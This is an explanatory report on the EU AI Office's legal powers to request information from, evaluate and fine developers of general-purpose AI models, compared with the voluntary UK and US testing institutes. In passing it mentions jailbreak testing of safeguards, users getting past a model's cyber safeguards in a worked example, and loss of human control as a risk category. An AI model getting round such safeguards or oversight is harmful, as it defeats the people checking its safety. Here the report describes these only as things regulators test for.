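# The EU AI Office as a regulator among voluntary government AI evaluators

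## What the AI Office and the AI safety institutes are

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its powers come from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It can demand information from the companies that develop these models and evaluate the models itself, and the Commission can then order changes or impose fines. Other governments have bodies that evaluate the same models, but these bodies rely on developers to give them access voluntarily and have no power to punish them. The best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as "AI safety institutes", and people in the field still use that name for all such bodies.

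The AI Office and the institutes seek much the same information about what the most advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. A government could arguably learn more either by having the power to compel and punish developers or by building a relationship of trust with them. A developer cannot lawfully refuse a regulator, but it may tell a tester it trusts things that it would keep from anyone able to fine it. Until recently there was little experience to judge by, because the EU's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026.

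### General-purpose models and systemic risk

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Older models mostly did one job each. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers, a model is general-purpose, regardless of how the developer brings it to market, if it shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products.

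The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, an exception that Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes in full in *General-purpose AI models*. This period before release is when the institutes most want to work. A developer's duties begin when the model reaches the market, but much of the work those duties require has to happen earlier.

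The Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Roughly, this is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, as the models spread through other companies' products. These developers must notify the Commission of such models, evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

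The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this class. It may have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Or the Commission may designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters in the model, the quality or size of its training data and the computation used to train it.

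The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would have to run continuously for about twelve days to reach that threshold.

The lawmakers knew this measure was crude. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, presents the number as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks of what models can do. The threshold is attractive because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a developer whose model exceeds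 the threshold argue from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, so a dispute over classification can involve evaluations.

### What it means to evaluate a model

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe evaluations as procedures that test AI systems across tasks to learn how they behave and what they can do. Safety evaluations focus on dangerous abilities and the measures meant to contain them. In its early programme, for example, the UK institute tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, or take a series of actions on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. The institute also tried to "jailbreak" the models, which means using prompts to get past their safeguards.

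The first three of those test capabilities, while jailbreaking tests safeguards. A model that declines to explain how to make a toxin may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and a safeguard that blocks the answer. An evaluator cannot tell which from ordinary prompts to the finished model alone.

Access is therefore important. With the least access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs through an interface, much as a paying customer would. Deeper access might mean a version of the model without its safeguards, the record of its intermediate reasoning, the developer's own test results, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Deeper access matters more now that companies sell models as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on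 agent evaluation, gives the example of booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the right flight was booked can miss a serious mistake along the way, so the tester needs to see the whole sequence of steps.

Timing also matters. Pre-deployment access means that an outside evaluator gets the model before release, while the developer can still fix a safeguard or hold the model back. Evaluators can also learn a good deal from a model after its release, but by then everyone else can learn from it too.

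### The AI Office and its timetable

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, which took effect on 21 February. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission wanted an office in place to prepare for the law before it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Araujo and colleagues mistakenly place the Office's launch after the Act's enactment.

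The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, DG CONNECT, and is not an independent agency. It had about 60 staff in 2024 and planned for more than 140. Of its five original units, one handles regulation and compliance, one handles AI safety, and three promote robotics, innovation and socially useful AI. The office therefore both regulates developers and helps Europe's AI industry grow. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the AI Office is responsible for models, so Araujo and colleagues overstate its role when they write that it regulates the whole AI market in the EU.

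Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and its article on confidentiality have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, on fines for developers of such models, and the Commission's powers to investigate those developers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. For the year in between, developers had duties that no EU body could enforce, and the AI Office had to rely on their cooperation, much as the AI safety institutes do. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

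The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the dates of the model rules unchanged, so press coverage of a "delayed" AI Act can mislead. "High-risk" is a different category from "systemic-risk" and refers to particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts these delays at 16 and 12 months respectively and adds that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

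### The institutes in London and Washington

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. Some observers took this to mean the institute would leave matters such as biased algorithms to others.

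UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department. The fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* records that responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. This places the institute close to the prime minister. It remains a research body, with no power of its own to fine a developer or block a release.

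The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency better known for measurement science. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it within NIST. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. By May 2026 it had voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

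In October 2026, CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did so because a September executive order, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, required US agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISSI is the same body, and nearly all of its dealings with developers and Brussels so far took place under the older name.

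NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a mandate that still rests on voluntary agreements. The center's evaluations are to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. The center is also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Act could easily fit that description, so the AI Office's closest American counterpart may be under instructions to oppose the law the AI Office enforces.

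### What has changed since 2024

Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, when the institutes were less than a year old, and their study is now best read as a record of how these bodies started. They grouped the UK and US institutes with Japan's, founded in February 2024, as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that were concerned with safety and had no regulatory powers. In their view, a small expert body could hire good people and move fast, and having no regulatory powers spared it much of the bureaucracy and political trouble that come with them. They classed the AI Office as a contemporary of the first wave but distinct from it. The Office had a safety unit and took part in the institutes' international meetings, which became a formal network in November 2024, but it also had a law to enforce.

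The institutes in London and Washington still have no regulatory powers, but the US centre, at least, is no longer distant from politics. AP reported in November 2026, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff there. The centre had lost two directors since April and had no permanent head. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

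In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal also reported, again citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre hasn't stopped publishing entirely, since NIST has listed a guide to incident response under the centre's new name. Still, a government may keep what it learns through voluntary agreements to itself, and the public may be unable to tell how much it learned.

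Araujo and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the EU would work at the frontier of evaluation except as a partner of the UK and the US, because of its limited resources, talent and access to the leading companies. The doubts about resources and talent may well still hold, but access no longer depends only on the companies' goodwill.

Their study also suggests that being part of government probably helped the first institutes negotiate access, because companies could expect stronger enforcement if they refused to cooperate. If that is right, voluntary testing always depended partly on the prospect of a law. That prospect now looks weaker in the United States, where AP reports that President Trump asked leading AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing". The EU now has such a law, and developers have to decide what to tell an office that can use their answers against them.

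## What the AI Act lets the AI Office demand

The AI Office's powers over developers come mainly from Articles 90 to 94 of the AI Act, with the fines in Article 101. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The Commission can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, then require the developer to change the model or take it off the market. Most cases will probably follow this order, but the Act lets the Commission skip steps. Some published accounts of the powers, including Christoph's, get important details wrong.

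The Act gives some of these tasks to the AI Office and others to the Commission, but the division has no legal effect. Under Article 3(47), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Digital Omnibus did not change the article numbers, so those in older commentaries still match the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

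### Duties that apply without a request

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities or of it becoming known that the model will meet it, whichever comes first. A developer can know well before training ends that its model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate computing power in advance. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification must give the estimated amount of computation and the method behind the estimate.

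A developer that disputes the classification can argue against it in the notification, but if it fails to convince the Commission, the model stays in the class. If a developer does not notify the Commission, and the Commission learns of the model some other way, the Commission can designate it. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

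The European Commission's *Article 53* applies to every developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that openly release a model's weights and design under a free licence are exempt from the duties on documentation and on informing other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 also requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

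Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties of evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires them to use evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The risks they must assess include those that stem from the model's development, which matters for the question of access before release.

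Because of these duties, a developer that obeys the law already has a written record of its own tests, so the AI Office rarely has to start from nothing. The developer must also cooperate "as necessary" when the Commission uses its powers. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements can see this record only if the developer decides to share it.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 oblige developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answers.

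The Commission has to connect its questions to a duty in the Act, which limits this power somewhat. A scientist at an institute, by contrast, can ask a developer about an odd test result simply because it seems worth following up. The connection is rarely hard to make for systemic-risk models, since the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad, but a developer could object to a request that looks like general research.

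The Scientific Panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, if the panel needs it for its own tasks and the access is necessary and proportionate. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground lets outside experts flag a model that its developer has failed to notify. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use any of its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to act.

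Before sending a request, the AI Office can invite the developer to what the Act calls a structured dialogue. In practice it starts with less formal talks. A European Commission FAQ describes "technical compliance dialogues", which the AI Office has held with developers since 2025, as its "first tool of choice", and says it uses its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient. Day to day, the AI Office may therefore work much as an institute does, but both sides know it can use those powers if the talks fail.

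### Evaluating the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the Board, for two reasons. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of a systemic-risk model, without any such condition. Christoph presents an alert from the Scientific Panel as the trigger for this kind of investigation, but the text reads "in particular following a qualified alert", which makes an alert the typical case and not a requirement. The AI Office can therefore evaluate the most advanced models without first requesting information.

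Article 92 provides for access through APIs (interfaces that let one program send inputs to another) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention the model's weights. Source code is the software people write to train and run a model, and a developer could plausibly have argued that it doesn't include the weights, which are produced by training.

The Commission closed this gap in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed arrangements for evaluations that Article 92 required and also covers the procedure for fines. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It names access to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the state of the system while it is in use, which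 evaluators may inspect and modify. Evaluators can get as much access as the developer gives its own employees, or more, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

Staff-level access would probably include versions of the model without safeguards. A voluntary tester has to negotiate for each of these things.

A developer could give evaluators an interface that is too slow, or allows too few queries, for a serious test. The European Commission rules forbid constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation" and allow the Commission to specify a minimum speed and capacity. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which the developer could otherwise use to study the tests and prepare its next model for them.

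Few people can do this work, and Christoph notes that the AI Office's own unit for systemic-risk models is small. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons. These checks protect the evaluation from bias, but they also count against specialists who test models for the companies commercially and who may be among the best qualified. Under the regulation, past contracts don't automatically disqualify them.

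Before it requests access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. The developer could avoid an evaluation if its own evidence satisfies the AI Office. But the dialogue is hard to separate from enforcement, because the invitation to it affects how long the Commission has to impose a fine. The Commission has five years from an infringement, and under the implementing regulation the invitation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

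### Corrective measures and the developer's rights

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request measures from the developer, who risks a fine for not complying. The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54. It can require steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. It can also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

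Oddly, the power to order compliance doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the special duties for systemic-risk models. Suppose a developer's documents show that it barely tested its model for help with cyber-attacks. The Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55. But to make the developer add safeguards, the Commission would, on a strict reading, have to evaluate the model first or threaten to restrict it. Evaluations therefore matter more than their place in the middle of the scheme suggests.

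If, during a structured dialogue, the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares such settlements to those in EU competition law, where companies often promise changes to end an investigation without a finding against them.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission can then act on a prima facie (first-sight) finding of an infringement, and can prevent a model from becoming available on the market. Developers may well contest this in court, because the Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), neither of which mentions interim measures. Those provisions authorise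 it to set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

In all these procedures, Article 94 gives developers the rights that companies have under Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). RGPD's *Article 94*, an unsigned guide, summarises these as the rights to know about the procedure, present their views and challenge the decision.

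### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps all fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. EU laws on data protection and online platforms set higher percentage caps, at 4% and 6%.

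The Commission can impose a fine if a developer, intentionally or negligently, did any of the following:

- breached the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph reports a lower ceiling on fines, of 1% or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore a request or deny access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. If refusing access cost a third as much as breaking the safety rules, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse. Under Article 101 the ceiling is the same for both, though a fine may still hurt a company less than losing the European market for a profitable model.

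The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings. Under the European Commission implementing regulation, the developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents that the findings mention, without other people's business secrets, while outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read most of the rest under strict terms. Anyone who volunteered documents to the Commission is deemed to have agreed to this access, so the developer's lawyers could read any test results that a private evaluator passes on.

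When the Commission sets a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made, including those in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model, but the fine doesn't itself provide access, and none of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices and copy what they want. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day of delay and would suit a stubborn refusal better than a single fine. But neither text sets a rate for them or plainly gives the Commission the power to impose them.

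### A worked example

Suppose a company called Norvane has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and sells a systemic-risk model in the EU. The AI Office hears that users have got past the model's safeguards against cyber-attacks and invites Norvane to a dialogue. Norvane's answers are vague, so the Commission sends a request under Article 91 for the results of its adversarial tests, with a deadline of four weeks. Norvane does not reply in time. It can already be fined for this if it acted intentionally or negligently.

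The missing answer also gives the AI Office grounds for an evaluation, because the Office cannot assess compliance from the information it has. After it consults the Board, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access to the model, with and without its safeguards, by a set date. Norvane obstructs the Commission a second time by refusing access on the grounds that its model is a trade secret. That is a poor excuse, since the Act's confidentiality rules (Article 78) bind the Commission and its experts.

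The Commission sends its preliminary findings, Norvane's lawyers respond, and the Commission decides on a fine. The fine can be at most 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. On Christoph's figures, the ceiling would have been €200 million. The actual fine would probably be below the ceiling, because it has to be proportionate to the infringement.

Suppose Norvane gives in a year later and the evaluators find that the safeguards work well. The fine can still stand, because ignoring the request and blocking the evaluation can each be fined even if the model is safe and Norvane breached no other duty. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that blocking an evaluation or refusing a request is "finable on its own". The good result might help Norvane argue in court that its conduct was less serious.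 A developer that is sure of its model therefore gains nothing legally by keeping the Commission away from it.

### Access before release

Norvane's model was already on sale. The Next Web also reported that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models before they launch in the EU. No article of the Act explicitly grants this power, and the Act's definitions suggest that the Commission doesn't have it.

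A new model still in the laboratory arguably isn't yet a general-purpose model under the Act, because the definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It also arguably has no "provider", the Act's word for the company that must grant access. Article 3(3), which the Future of Life Institute quotes, defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Under Recital 97, which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes, the developer must comply once it places the model on the market after such research.

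Article 52 supports the case for an earlier power. It requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission as soon as it becomes known that a model will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities, which may be in the middle of training. This duty would make little sense if neither a provider nor a general-purpose model existed until release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as quoted by PPC Land, also support the case, because they place the start of a model's lifecycle "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. The law firm Freshfields connects this with Recitals 114 and 115, under which developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle. If those duties apply during development, the Commission could argue that its power to check them does too.

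The argument is respectable, but it bases a power to compel access on a duty to send a notice. The guidelines are also non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes, and a court would start from the definitions in the Act. The Commission's FAQ lists access for evaluations among the new powers but does not state that this power applies before release. The Next Web's claim is too strong for a wholly new model, and a provider could seriously challenge a fine for refusing early access.

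The AI Office has a better case when the developer is testing a new version of a model that is already on the market. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original developer builds on the same large pre-training run, before or after release, is part of the same model. An unreleased update would then be part of a model that Article 92 already covers. But a developer might use the same reasoning to claim that a recent update to a model from before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

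A model can also count as on the market before its public release. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of systemic-risk models. If a developer's European staff work with such a model for months before its launch, the developer may therefore have to give the Commission access during those months. Use by staff in California probably would not have the same effect, because the rules apply to companies that place models on the EU market.

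The Act doesn't require a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. The developer of a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission but doesn't have to wait for a reply, so a company that has carried out its other duties could release the model the day after notifying. The closest thing to a veto is the Commission's power to order interim measures, which requires urgency and an apparent infringement.

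The AI Office can learn about a developer's pre-release tests by requesting the documentation, but mostly after the model is released. If it wants to test a new model while the developer can still change it, it will usually have to ask for access, as the institutes do, and the developer can refuse.

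## The Code of Practice and developers' reluctance to sign it

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and signing it is voluntary. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, meant for developers of systemic-risk models, commits signatories to give the AI Office several documents.

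### What a signatory gives the AI Office

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins its safety chapter with the framework, a document in which a signatory describes how it decides whether its models are safe enough to develop and release. The signatory must define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must do this for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

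The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. These forecasts give the AI Office some warning of models that it may have no power to test before release. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it, so the copy should arrive about a week before the release at the latest.

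The model report deals with a particular model. Its main contents are:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it should behave, including the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message;
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
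- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow;
- the company's plans for developing the model further over the next six months.

The signatory must also compare the model's risks with its safeguards on to its risks when testers do all they can to bring out its abilities. This helps officials distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one whose safeguards hide it. Officials can use the random samples to check the company's scoring, and they can ask for more.

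A signatory has to give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. Officials may first see the report on launch day, and the company doesn't have to wait for them to read it. The company can send the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the company went ahead and how the model changes the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the full test results, so the public could have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

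The Code allows redactions in the AI Office's copy of the report only where national security laws require them. An American developer could presumably leave out test results that the US government has classified, but it couldn't leave out a trade secret. Signatories publish only a summary for the public, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

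Signatories must update a report when something seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

### Incidents and outside evaluators

When a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

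| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later, but the final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. A near miss doesn't require an incident report, though the company may have to update its model report.

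The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model before its release, besides the company's own tests. These evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's intermediate reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when it shows, with benchmarks and a risk analysis, that its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call, and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The company judges for itself whether an exception applies, but it must justify this in the model report.

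The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or otherwise, but the Code's definition doesn't seem to exclude government institutes. A developer might therefore be able to use a voluntary test by UK AISI to meet a commitment to the AI Office. UK AISI would still decide whether to publish its findings, and a confidentiality agreement could keep its report out of the developer's model report.

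### Who signed and what they said

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and, separately, xAI. An earlier Commission list had 28. Several small companies had since dropped off, but none of the large developers had changed its position. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, appear on neither list.

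In July 2026, Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). That code does not cover reporting systemic risks.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, explained the company's refusal to sign the general-purpose Code in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes him objecting to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

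Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. The Code includes outside evaluations and forecasts of future models, which Article 55 of the Act doesn't explicitly require. But the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad, and a developer that dislikes the Code's way of fulfilling it can propose another.

xAI said that it "supports AI safety", in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The same statement criticised other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. xAI now has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

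The companies that signed weren't all enthusiastic. Google warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe, and Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. OpenAI, however, saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, The Decoder reported. OpenAI still supported the Code a year later, when *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered the company's account of how its safety work fits the Code. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" in a Reuters interview that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces.

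Google warned about the downsides of disclosure, which is the closest any of these companies came to saying that developers will tell an enforcer less, but in that warning it did not threaten to withhold anything. Meta complained about legal uncertainty and the Code's scope. None of these companies has confirmed that developers hold back because the AI Office can punish them, so that explanation remains an inference from their incentives.

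### What signing changes

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office supervises signatories mainly by monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. Developers that don't sign must report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. They may also get more requests for information and model access than signatories, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing.

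*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. This fits the Act, under which the Commission considers a developer's commitments when it sets a fine. But signatories can still be fined. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) overstates the benefit of signing when it claims that signing creates a presumption of compliance. Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its duties under the Act continue.

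Meta's refusal to sign the Code is weak evidence that it wanted to keep information from the AI Office, because the company still has to explain its compliance measures and may face more questions than its competitors. It may instead have wanted to avoid commitments that the Act doesn't clearly require, or to negotiate its own way of complying.

### Why a developer might tell an enforcer less

A candid model report may help the Commission to justify fining the developer, because a fine requires intent or negligence. Suppose a report describes a weakness in a model's safeguards, and criminals later use that weakness in a cyber-attack. The report would be evidence that the developer knew about the weakness and released the model anyway.

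The Code offers limited protection against this. Samwald and colleagues specify that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover everything a signatory sends. But neither provision creates a firewall that would stop officials from using voluntarily disclosed information to punish the company. Officials must keep a report secret from outsiders, but they can still rely on it in their own investigation.

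A worrying test result can also lead to an evaluation and then to orders from the Commission. An institute with the same result can only advise the developer or warn its own government.

Secrets may also leak. A model report can contain a company's development plans, new technical methods and descriptions of its security, which would interest both competitors and hackers. Every additional copy adds some risk, even if everyone entitled to read it follows the rules. Sharing reports with institutes carries this risk too, so it is a reason against disclosure in general more than against disclosure to an enforcer.

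Finally, a company that tests its model thoroughly and reports every failure may appear more dangerous than one that tests lightly and finds little. Martino Lena argues that a developer can meet the Code's requirements "while disclosing little", because the Code lets developers define what is relevant.

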